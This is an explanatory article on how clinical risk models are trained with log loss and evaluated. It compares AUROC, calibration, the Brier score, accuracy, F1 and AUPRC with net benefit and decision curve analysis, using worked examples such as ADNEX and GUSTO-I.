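# Clinical evaluation metrics and training losses: choosing metrics that reflect decisions, and why some cannot be optimised by gradient descent

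## How a risk model is fitted and how it is used to decide

A clinical risk model, also called a clinical prediction model, is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will suffer some event within a stated time. It uses information such as the patient's age, symptoms, blood pressure, laboratory results and sometimes images. For instance, PREDICT estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer, and ISARIC 4C estimates the risk that a patient with acute covid-19 will deteriorate. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for covid-19, but report that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

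Doctors consult a risk model to decide whether to take a biopsy, start a drug, order a scan or refer the patient to a specialist centre. Each decision is a yes or a no, but the model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, so somebody has to choose how high the risk must be to act on it.

### Fitting, choosing and judging

The example here is a model from *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) that uses eight predictors to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers used data from 2,188 patients in GUSTO-I, a large trial of heart attack treatment, and 135 of these patients died. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each predictor value by a coefficient, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability using an S-shaped curve.

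Fitting the model means finding values for its parameters, the coefficients. Software does this by minimising a training loss, a single number that measures how badly the predictions match the outcomes in the training data. Logistic regression and many neural networks use log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, averaged over patients. For a patient who died, the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if the predicted risk of death was 80%, and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30 if it was 10%. For a survivor with a predicted risk of 10%, the model gave survival a probability of 90%, so the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11.

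Log loss changes smoothly as the coefficients change, so it has a slope for each coefficient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that coefficient went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent computes the gradient, moves every coefficient a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. In logistic regression, the slope for one coefficient is the average, over patients, of (predicted risk − outcome) × predictor value, where the outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival. A patient who died with a predicted risk of 0.30 therefore contributes an error of −0.70, which pushes the predicted risk for similar patients upwards. The error is never exactly zero, so every patient has some influence on the fit. Statistical packages often use a faster related method that also needs the slopes.

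Most methods also have hyperparameters, which are settings that somebody must choose before fitting starts. In penalised regression, for example, the software adds a penalty for large coefficients to the log loss. This shrinks the coefficients towards zero and makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in a small dataset. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) recommends such penalties. Modellers often choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. The modeller divides the training patients into, say, ten groups, fits the model with a given penalty strength on nine of them, computes a metric on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The modeller then chooses the strength with the best average metric.

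Developers of neural networks must also choose when to stop training. Training proceeds in epochs, each one pass through the data, and the developer can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond validation loss*, trained a network for 40 epochs to recognise twin pregnancies on ultrasound, which gave them 40 candidate models. To pick one, the developer computes a number for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the best result. This step requires no gradient, so the number can be anything calculable from predictions and outcomes. By convention, developers still use the training loss, computed on a separate set of validation patients. Delahunt and colleagues attribute this partly to software, since common frameworks such as PyTorch automatically apply the same loss to both sets.

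The last stage is to evaluate the finished model on patients whose data were not used for fitting or choosing. For the heart attack model, these were the other 38,642 patients in GUSTO-I. This stage doesn't need a gradient either, because the model no longer changes.

The experiment in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) includes all three stages. For the standard version of one model, an ensemble of decision trees built with the program XGBoost, the researchers used log loss to fit the parameters and then to choose the hyperparameters on inner validation groups. They used net benefit, which scores the decisions that follow from the predictions, only on the outer test groups, which they had kept aside throughout.

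### Measuring the predictions themselves

Before net benefit came into use, researchers judged models mainly with metrics of prediction quality, which they still report. One of these, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better. A patient who died with a predicted risk of 80% has a squared difference of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who died with a predicted risk of 10% has a squared difference of 0.81. The heart attack model's score of 0.059 is low partly because few patients died. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of the patients have the outcome, and 0.09 when one in ten does. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper metrics, meaning that on average no set of predictions can score better than the true probabilities.

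Discrimination is the extent to which patients with the outcome get higher predicted risks than patients without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with a disease have predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and two without it have 0.3 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who doesn't, and in three of them the patient with the disease has the higher risk, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The heart attack model had an AUROC of 0.81 on the new patients.

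The AUROC also shows why a model has to be judged on new patients. Collins and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from a trial with 20,207 trauma patients, and fitted models to predict death in hospital using four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. A model fitted on the whole dataset had an AUROC of 0.815. When the researchers tested models on the same small samples they had used to fit them, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and was on average far too high.

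Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. The heart attack model was right on average, with 1.01 observed deaths for each one expected. Its predictions were accurate up to about 15% but too high above 20%. A model can also rank patients well and still get the level of risk wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its running example. Among 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but 434 of them had a malignant tumour, 23% more than the model predicted.

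Such an error matters because doctors act on the level of risk as well as the ranking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing every risk predicted by a prostate cancer model by ten. This does not change the ranking of patients or the AUROC, but a man whose risk is 40% would be told it is 4%, and he would probably decline the biopsy he needs.

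### From benefit and harm to a threshold

The doctor treats a patient whose predicted risk is at or above a decision threshold, t. ("Treat" here means whatever action is being decided on, including a biopsy or a referral.) The threshold follows from how much treatment helps a patient with the disease and how much it harms a patient without it. *Tailored Bayes* (Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues, 2021) gives the full derivation.

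There are four possible results, and each has a value, or utility: treating a patient who has the disease (a true positive, U_TP), failing to treat such a patient (a false negative, U_FN), treating a patient who does not have the disease (a false positive, U_FP), and leaving such a patient alone (a true negative, U_TN). Two differences between them carry the whole argument:

B = U_TP − U_FN, the benefit of treating a patient with the disease

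H = U_TN − U_FP, the harm of treating a patient without it

Now take a patient whose probability of disease is p. Compared with doing nothing, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is pB − (1 − p)H. At low p this is negative and at high p it is positive. The threshold is the point where it equals zero and the doctor has no reason to prefer either course:

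tB = (1 − t)H, and therefore t = H/(H + B)

The same equation can be rearranged as t/(1 − t) = H/B, so the odds at the threshold equal the ratio of harm to benefit. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so a doctor who treats at 10% judges the benefit of treating one true positive to be equal to the harm of treating nine false positives. At 5% the number of false positives is 19. Choosing a threshold requires only this ratio, not separate values for the four utilities.

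The idea that a physician should compare the probability of disease with a threshold is much older than current risk models. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived one threshold for ordering a test and another for treating without testing.

A doctor can find the threshold by asking, for example, how many men they would be prepared to biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. Sometimes the threshold can be calculated from the effects of a treatment. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% but causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of those who take it. For a patient at 10% risk, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point, which balances the 1% risk of the side effect, so the threshold is 10%.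 If the drug lowered the relative risk by 20%, the threshold would be 5%.

Reasonable people will still disagree about the threshold. For ADNEX, where the choice is between advanced and conservative surgery, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, although 10% is commonly recommended.

### Net benefit

Once there is a threshold, one can calculate what a model's decisions are worth on average. The expected utility of following the model is the sum of the four utilities, each multiplied by the share of patients who end up in that group. Treating no one also has an expected utility: patients with the disease all get U_FN and the rest all get U_TN. Subtract the second sum from the first, and everything cancels for the patients whom the model leaves untreated. What remains is

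(share of true positives) × B − (share of false positives) × H

Dividing by B, and replacing H/B with the odds at the threshold, gives net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. Because of the division by B, the unit is true positives per patient. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding and treating five patients with the disease in every 100, with no unnecessary treatment at all.

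Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the threshold is 5%. The model predicts a risk of 5% or more for 390 patients, of whom 90 have the disease and 300 do not. The odds at the threshold are 0.05/0.95, or 1/19.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 90 | 300 | 0.090 − 0.300/19 = 0.0742 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/19 = 0.0526 |
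| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the best of the three. Per 1,000 patients, compared with treating everyone, it misses 10 with the disease and spares 600 without it from unnecessary treatment. At 19 to one, the 10 missed patients weigh as much as 190 unnecessary treatments, so the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 410 unnecessary treatments. Dividing 410 by 19 gives about 22 true positives per 1,000, which is the difference between 0.0742 and 0.0526.

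Treating everyone is often the harder baseline for a model to beat. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would already yield 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer.

### Reading a decision curve

All of this depends on the threshold t, and doctors and patients differ about where to set it. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed calculating net benefit over a range of thresholds and plotting the result. Their method needs only the dataset on which the models are tested, whereas earlier forms of decision analysis often needed extra data on outcomes and costs. They applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

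A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. At each threshold, one counts the true and false positives and uses them to compute net benefit. Each model has a line, and so do the two default strategies of treating no one and treating everyone. The line for treating no one is flat at zero. The line for treating everyone starts at the prevalence of the disease, slopes downwards, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. The strategy with the highest line at a given threshold is the best one for a doctor or patient with that threshold.

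Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through a hypothetical blood marker for prostate cancer. All 100 men in the example have raised levels of prostate specific antigen, the usual reason for a biopsy, and 25 of them have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Three points from the resulting curve are enough to show how it behaves:

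| Threshold | Biopsy all men | Biopsy if marker positive | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.211 | 0.194 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0 |

Using the marker means missing three cancers to avoid 25 biopsies. That trade-off is worthwhile only for patients whose threshold is above about 11%, where the two lines cross, and a doctor could not have identified those patients from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33%. In the same example, a risk model did better than the marker and both defaults at every threshold except the very lowest, where slight miscalibration made it worse than biopsy for all.

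The range of thresholds on the plot needs a clinical justification. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues chose 5% to 20%. Their illustrative urologist reasons that the risk of cancer should at least exceed the risk of infection from a biopsy, which is about 4%, and that hardly any patient would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. Differences between the curves at a threshold of 60% are therefore irrelevant, however large they are.

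A model's line can also run below both defaults, in which case doctors would do better to ignore the model. In a British study of cardiovascular risk, the Framingham model, developed on American data, had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold, while QRISK, developed on British patients, did better. If a model requires a burdensome test, the analyst can subtract that burden from the model's net benefit. For example, if doctors would perform at most 30 magnetic resonance scans to find one high-grade cancer, assuming the scan were perfect, the analyst subtracts 1/30, or 0.033, at every threshold.

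Net benefit thus measures what a doctor wants to know about a model, which is whether patients will be better off if decisions follow it. Its calculation does not involve log loss, yet Gorgels and colleagues note that developers typically train their models on log loss and use net benefit only for evaluation. The gradient of net benefit is zero almost everywhere, which is an obstacle to training, but smooth approximations can get around it, and choosing among candidate models does not require a gradient. If net benefit is what matters, why do developers not train the model on it?

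## Which metrics reflect a clinical decision

Training a model on net benefit makes sense only if net benefit is the right metric, and researchers have dozens of others to choose from. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that writes guidance on statistical methods for observational studies, and The Lancet Digital Health published the final version in December 2025.

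### The STRATOS criteria

The guidance covers 32 metrics for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, in five domains:

| Domain | Question | Metrics | Meet both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do patients with the outcome get higher predicted risks? | 3 | 1 |
| Calibration | Do predicted risks match observed frequencies? | 6 | 6 |
| Overall performance | How close are predicted risks to the outcomes? | 9 | 7 |
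| Classification | Are patients on the correct side of the threshold? | 11 | 0 |
| Clinical utility | Do the classifications lead to better decisions? | 3 | 3 |

The first criterion is that a metric must be proper. Log loss and the Brier score are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Net benefit is semi-proper, because some wrong probabilities score equally well. At a threshold of 10%, a patient whose true risk is 30% gets the same treatment whether the model predicts 15% or 90%, so net benefit is the same too.

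The second criterion is that a metric should either describe the predictions statistically, without regard to which errors matter more, or measure the value of decisions, with false positives and false negatives weighted by their actual consequences. A metric that mixes the two is hard to interpret.

Seventeen metrics meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither. Of the 14, 12 are improper, and the other two, the area under the precision-recall curve and the partial AUROC, mix statistical performance with decision value. Even sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as high risk, is improper, because a model can reach 100% by predicting a high risk for everyone. The guidance still allows researchers to report it as a description, alongside specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as low risk.

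Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include the AUROC, a calibration plot of observed frequency against predicted risk, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the outcome. The AUROC and the calibration plot help developers improve a model. A low AUROC suggests that the model needs better predictors, and poor calibration often indicates that the developers have misunderstood the setting. But good results on both do not justify using the model in practice, so the list also includes clinical utility.

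### How wrong probabilities can score better

A small invented example shows what goes wrong with an improper metric. Suppose the threshold is 10% and 1,000 patients fall into three groups:

| Group | Patients | True risk | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 4% | 20 | 480 |
| Middle | 300 | 15% | 45 | 255 |
| High | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |

One model gives every patient the true risk, so the doctor treats the middle and high groups. A second model makes the same predictions except for the middle group, which it puts at 5%, so the doctor treats only the high group.

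| Metric | True probabilities | Wrong probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.645 | 0.855 |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity + specificity | 1.48 | 1.55 |
| Net benefit | 0.128 | 0.111 |

The wrong model does better on every metric except net benefit. It spares 255 healthy patients from treatment and misses 45 who are ill. Accuracy rises because 255 is more than 45. But at a threshold of 10%, each missed patient counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments. The 45 missed patients therefore count as much as 405 unnecessary treatments, which is more than the 255 avoided, so patients are worse off overall.

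Van Calster and colleagues found the same in a simulation of 2,000 datasets with 1,000 patients each, a prevalence of 30% and a threshold of 10%. They distorted the true probabilities by subtracting 1 from the log-odds, which turns a risk of 20% into about 8%. The distortion raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.61, F1 from 0.50 to 0.56, and sensitivity plus specificity from 1.13 to 1.33, but lowered net benefit from 0.231 to 0.210. Treating everyone would have given a net benefit of about 0.227, so it would have been better than following the distorted model, despite that model's higher accuracy.

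### What the metrics tell a clinician about ADNEX

The problem also arises with real patients. Because the ovarian tumour model ADNEX had predicted too few malignant tumours among the 894 women, the researchers recalibrated it, using logistic regression to adjust the predicted risks to the observed outcomes without changing the ranking of the women. These are the results before and after, with the last six rows at the 10% threshold:

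| Metric | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Observed / expected cancers | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 score | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.716 | 0.614 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The recalibrated model gives more realistic risks, but its accuracy is ten percentage points lower. The percentages imply that it finds 13 more cancers and sends 105 more women with benign tumours to advanced surgery. At nine unnecessary operations per cancer found, 13 more cancers would justify 117 such operations, so the change is a slight improvement, as net benefit correctly shows.

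Each row is useful for a different question. The AUROC shows that ADNEX is good at ranking women by risk, but a surgeon can't use it to decide whom to operate on. Given the ratio of observed to expected cancers, a woman with a predicted risk of 10% is probably at higher risk than that. A doctor can use the positive predictive value, also called precision, when talking to a patient. About 72 of every 100 women above the threshold have a malignant tumour. Of the 316 women below it, 20 (about 6%) had one.

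Only net benefit helps a surgeon decide whether to use ADNEX at all, by comparing it with the better of the two default strategies. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in validation studies, uses this difference in net benefit as its measure of clinical utility. For the original ADNEX, the advantage over advanced surgery for everyone is about 0.014. ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers, which is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary operations per 100 women without missing any cancer. ADNEX also had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every reasonable threshold, from 5% to 40%.

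Some models fail this test. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) presents a model that detects a heart valve defect on ultrasound. Its net benefit is above zero at every threshold examined, but below a threshold of about 23%, treating every patient as having the defect gives a slightly higher net benefit. The defect was common among the patients studied.

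Net benefit can also show that a statistically significant improvement is too small to matter. *Added value of cell‐free DNA over clinical and ultrasound information* (2025) combined ADNEX with blood tests for tumour DNA. The improvement was statistically significant, but net benefit at the 10% threshold rose by only 0.0017 to 0.0020. Doctors would have to test at least 453 women for each additional true positive.

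### The costs implied by accuracy and F1

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, work out which costs common metrics imply. They use regret, the expected cost of a model's errors compared with perfect decisions. If a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, then

regret = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n

where FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives among n patients. When c is 1/2, accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret. Accuracy is therefore a measure of decision quality only if a missed cancer is exactly as bad as an unnecessary operation. For a calibrated model the best threshold equals c, so accuracy suits a doctor who acts at 50%, which is rare in medicine. It can also be high for a useless model. If one patient in 100 is ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is 99% accurate.

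Some researchers look for the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This sum gives the group of patients with the disease the same weight as the group without it, and it is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence. For ADNEX that would be 49%, which is higher than any threshold the clinicians considered reasonable. Van Calster and colleagues reject the practice because the threshold should come from medical considerations, not a search through the data.

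The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not include true negatives, so it stays the same however many healthy patients the model correctly leaves untreated. Net benefit has no separate term for true negatives either, but it accounts for them through the harm of a false positive, which is the difference between treating a healthy patient and not treating them. F1 also depends on which outcome counts as positive. For the same ADNEX classifications, it is 0.82 when malignant tumours are the positive class and 0.76 when benign tumours are.

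F1 also has an implied threshold. Treating one more patient with risk p adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half of the current F1. In the invented example F1 was 0.48, which put the threshold at 24%, so F1 improved when the doctor stopped treating patients with a risk of 15%. For ADNEX the threshold would be about 41%. The threshold rises as the model gets better, and it doesn't depend on how surgery helps or harms patients.

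### Metrics based on ranks

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can be high even when all of them are far too low, and even a perfect AUROC does not show that a model is useful. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend it because ranking is a basic requirement of any model, and the AUROC measures ranking without assuming how harmful each type of error is.

Flores and colleagues are more critical of the AUROC. They cite the statistician David Hand's result that, for a calibrated model, the AUROC is a rescaled average of regret over many cost ratios, with weights determined by the model's own predicted risks. If most patients in a screening programme have predicted risks near 2%, most of the weight falls on decisions with a threshold near 2%, whatever doctors and patients think about the harm of a biopsy. This is a good reason not to use the AUROC to choose between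 models for a decision at a known threshold, but it doesn't count against reporting the AUROC as a description of ranking, which is all the STRATOS guidance asks for.

The partial AUROC is meant to be more clinically relevant because it uses only part of the curve, such as the part where sensitivity is at least 80%. For ADNEX this area is 0.14 out of a possible 0.20, which corresponds to an average specificity of about 70% over that range. The range is hard to choose because the risk threshold that achieves a given sensitivity, such as at least 90%, depends on the model's specificity and on how common the disease is. That threshold might be 20% in one hospital and 2% in another, and these imply very different views of how many unnecessary operations are acceptable.

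The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) over all thresholds, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Like F1, it leaves out the true negatives. It also depends on prevalence. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, whereas its AUROC is always 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using AUPRC for clinical decisions because it measures more than ranking but doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

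### The case for F1 and the AUPRC in rare diseases

Other experts recommend some of the metrics that the STRATOS guidance rejects, though no formal reply to it seems to have appeared by December 2026. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), writing in *ESR Essentials* on behalf of the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, strongly prefer F1 to accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. They also regard the AUPRC as far more informative than the AUROC when prevalence is low. They do not mention net benefit in their key recommendations.

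A model can have an impressive AUROC and still produce mostly false alarms. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, a 2026 paper on F scores, gives the example of screening for trisomy in pregnancy. Because nearly all the pregnancies were unaffected, standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUROC despite poor sensitivity. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* uses the AUPRC as a main metric partly because it penalises false positives more heavily than the AUROC when positives are rare. However, it also reports sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 50%, which would make sense for a clinical decision only if false positives and false negatives were equally harmful.

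The concern about false alarms is justified, because a test's precision depends on how common the disease is. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% if half of the patients have the disease, but about 8% if one in 100 has it. Among 1,000 patients, it would then find 9 of the 10 who are ill but also flag 99 who are healthy. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC do not reflect this drop in precision.

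But whether 8% is too low depends on the decision. Net benefit is above zero exactly when precision is higher than the risk threshold. A precision of 8% is good enough for a doctor who would order a cheap, harmless scan at a risk of 5%, but too low for one who would operate only at a risk of 10% or more. F1 and the AUPRC penalise low precision equally in both cases. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the harm of an error depends on the decision, not on how rare the disease is in the population. A decision curve accounts for the false positives that worry the radiologists, and weights them according to the decision.

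The two camps disagree less than their lists of metrics suggest. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting the AUPRC, predictive values, calibration and decision curves alongside the AUROC. Some of the disagreement comes from considering different tasks. When software marks suspicious spots on a scan, nobody can count the true negatives, because there is no definite number of places without a lesion. The STRATOS guidance does not cover such tasks. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) covers them with a framework in which researchers first describe the imaging problem and then choose metrics to match. Several of the STRATOS authors also worked on that framework.

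### Current practice and decisions with limited places

Most researchers report the metrics that fit clinical decisions least well. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers that modelled a yes-or-no outcome, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 78.8% reported the AUROC, 33.6% accuracy and 27.7% the AUPRC. Fewer than 15% of papers reported a strictly proper metric such as the Brier score. Flores and colleagues checked only a few papers by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

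They explain that whether ranking metrics are appropriate depends on whether decisions are independent. A biopsy for one man does not normally prevent a biopsy for another, so the doctor can compare each man's risk with the threshold. But if an intensive care unit has ten free beds, giving one to a patient takes it away from someone else, and the number of patients the hospital can admit is fixed in advance.

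With a fixed number of places K, the costs drop out of the comparison between models. Let P be the number of patients who need a bed and TP the number of those who get one. Then there are K − TP false positives and P − TP false negatives, and the total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

Only TP differs between models, so the best model is the one that puts the most patients in need among its top K. Precision among the top K therefore ranks models in the same order as net benefit. Calibration no longer matters, because only the ranking of patients determines who gets a place. Flores and colleagues consider the AUROC reasonable when K varies or is unknown.

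This reasoning holds only if more than K patients would benefit. If ten beds are free and only six patients are above the threshold, the hospital should leave four beds empty, and the decisions are independent again. A further check of the conference papers, using a stronger language model, suggested that the great majority concerned independent decisions. The AUROC's popularity in health research is therefore hard to justify by a shortage of beds or staff.

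### The limits of net benefit

Net benefit is useful only if the threshold is appropriate, and people can reasonably disagree about the threshold. In *A Cost Consequence Analysis of Seven Diagnostic Strategies for Ovarian Cancer*, Perry, Griffin and colleagues (2025) found that diagnosing suspected ovarian cancer using ADNEX with a threshold of 3% led to the fewest cancer deaths but cost the most. No strategy was best on every outcome, and they recommended a two-step strategy with a threshold of 10%. The 3% threshold is below the range of 5% to 40% that clinicians gave for choosing between types of surgery, so a range that suits one decision may not suit another, even with the same model and disease.

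The dispute is also about values. The Medical Republic's *What's the best way to predict ovarian cancer risk?* describes a study whose researchers proposed ADNEX as the new standard of care and prioritised sensitivity, with support from patient advocates. They accepted that this could cause more false positives, which would increase anxiety and hospital workloads. An accompanying commentary shared these concerns and called the recommendation premature. A decision curve shows the net benefit at each threshold, but not which threshold is right.

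Sampling error is another difficulty. The 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's net benefit runs from 0.411 to 0.475, which is wide compared with its advantage of 0.014 over operating on everyone. The interval overstates the uncertainty about that advantage, because both strategies score higher in a sample with more cancers. Van Calster and colleagues advise against confidence intervals for net benefit because a decision maker should choose the option with the highest expected value, even if the difference is not statistically significant. They acknowledge that this is debated. A developer with a small dataset still needs some way to tell whether a difference would persist in new patients.

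The calculation also assumes that every patient above the threshold is treated and every patient below it is not. In practice, doctors sometimes overrule models and patients refuse operations. If this happens often, the actual benefit may be quite different from the calculated one.

A more serious problem is that the outcomes in the data depend on how doctors treated the patients. Suppose a hospital has always monitored a certain group of patients closely, and few of them die as a result. A model fitted to its records will correctly predict a low risk for this group, and can be well calibrated and have a high net benefit. If doctors then stop the monitoring because the predicted risk is low, more of these patients will die. This situation requires prediction under hypothetical treatments, which the STRATOS guidance does not cover.

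A high net benefit does not prove that patients will fare better, because it is calculated from existing records and relies on an assumed ratio of benefit to harm. To find out whether a model improves health, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not, preferably in a randomised trial.

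## Whether log loss and the Brier score already measure decisions

Log loss and the Brier score are proper metrics, and gradient descent can minimise either. If they also measured the value of decisions, developers could train and evaluate a model with the same metric. Statisticians disagree about whether they measure that value. The debate began with the Brier score, but the mathematics behind it applies equally to log loss.

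### The case against the Brier score

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that nobody should use the Brier score to decide whether a test or model should be used in the clinic, or which of two is better for patients. (Vickers also co-developed decision curve analysis.) They were responding to studies that had used the score this way. For example, one research team used Brier scores to select models of how women respond to ovarian stimulation, then recommended the models to doctors choosing between two doses.

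The main example is cancer surgery. The cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes adds relatively little harm to the operation, but leaving cancerous nodes behind leads to a recurrence, so the surgeon should remove the nodes even when the risk of spread is low. The surgeon can use a sensitive test (95% sensitivity, 50% specificity) or a specific test (50% sensitivity, 95% specificity).

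To calculate a Brier score for a yes-or-no test, Assel and colleagues treat a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative result as 0%. The squared error is then 1 for every wrong result and 0 for every right one, so the Brier score is the share of patients the test misclassifies. Among 1,000 patients, the specific test misses 100 cases of spread and raises 40 false alarms, giving a Brier score of 0.14. The sensitive test misses only 10 cases but raises 400 false alarms, giving a score of 0.41.

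The full comparison also includes the two default strategies and four versions of a prediction model, all with an AUROC of 0.75:

| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 |
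| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model, overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model, underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Model, severely underestimates risk | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

At a threshold of 5%, one missed case counts as much as 19 unnecessary node removals. The sensitive test is then the best option in the table, but it has the second-worst Brier score, better only than that of treating everyone.

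The Brier score similarly misranks the options in the other three scenarios. Removing the nodes from every patient is a sensible policy here, but its Brier score is far worse than that of a model that severely underestimates risk. The model that overestimates risk has a much better Brier score than the sensitive test, although a model with this AUROC would have a specificity of only about 25% at the test's sensitivity of 95%. Of the two models miscalibrated in opposite directions, the one that underestimates risk has the better Brier score, even though underestimation is more dangerous when a missed case does so much harm.

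The crude coding of test results as 0% and 100% exaggerates the difference in Brier scores but does not cause it. Assel and colleagues also replaced these figures with the actual share of patients with each test result whose cancer had spread. The Brier scores moved closer together, but the specific test still scored better, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive one. Log loss for the same risks is also lower for the specific test, at 0.393 against 0.418, so a surgeon who relied on it would also pick the wrong test.

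Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, likewise distinguishes between predictions that are close to the true probabilities and predictions that are useful to a clinician. If a prediction is off by 10 percentage points, the expected Brier score rises by 0.1² = 0.01, whatever the true risk is. Predicting 5% for a patient whose risk is 15% therefore raises the expected score by the same amount as predicting 50% for a patient whose risk is 60%. If patients are treated when their predicted risk is above 10%, only the first patient gets the wrong treatment.

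Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of model development. They left open whether a variant that weights false positives and false negatives differently would do better, and later researchers have developed several such variants.

### Regret and net benefit at one threshold

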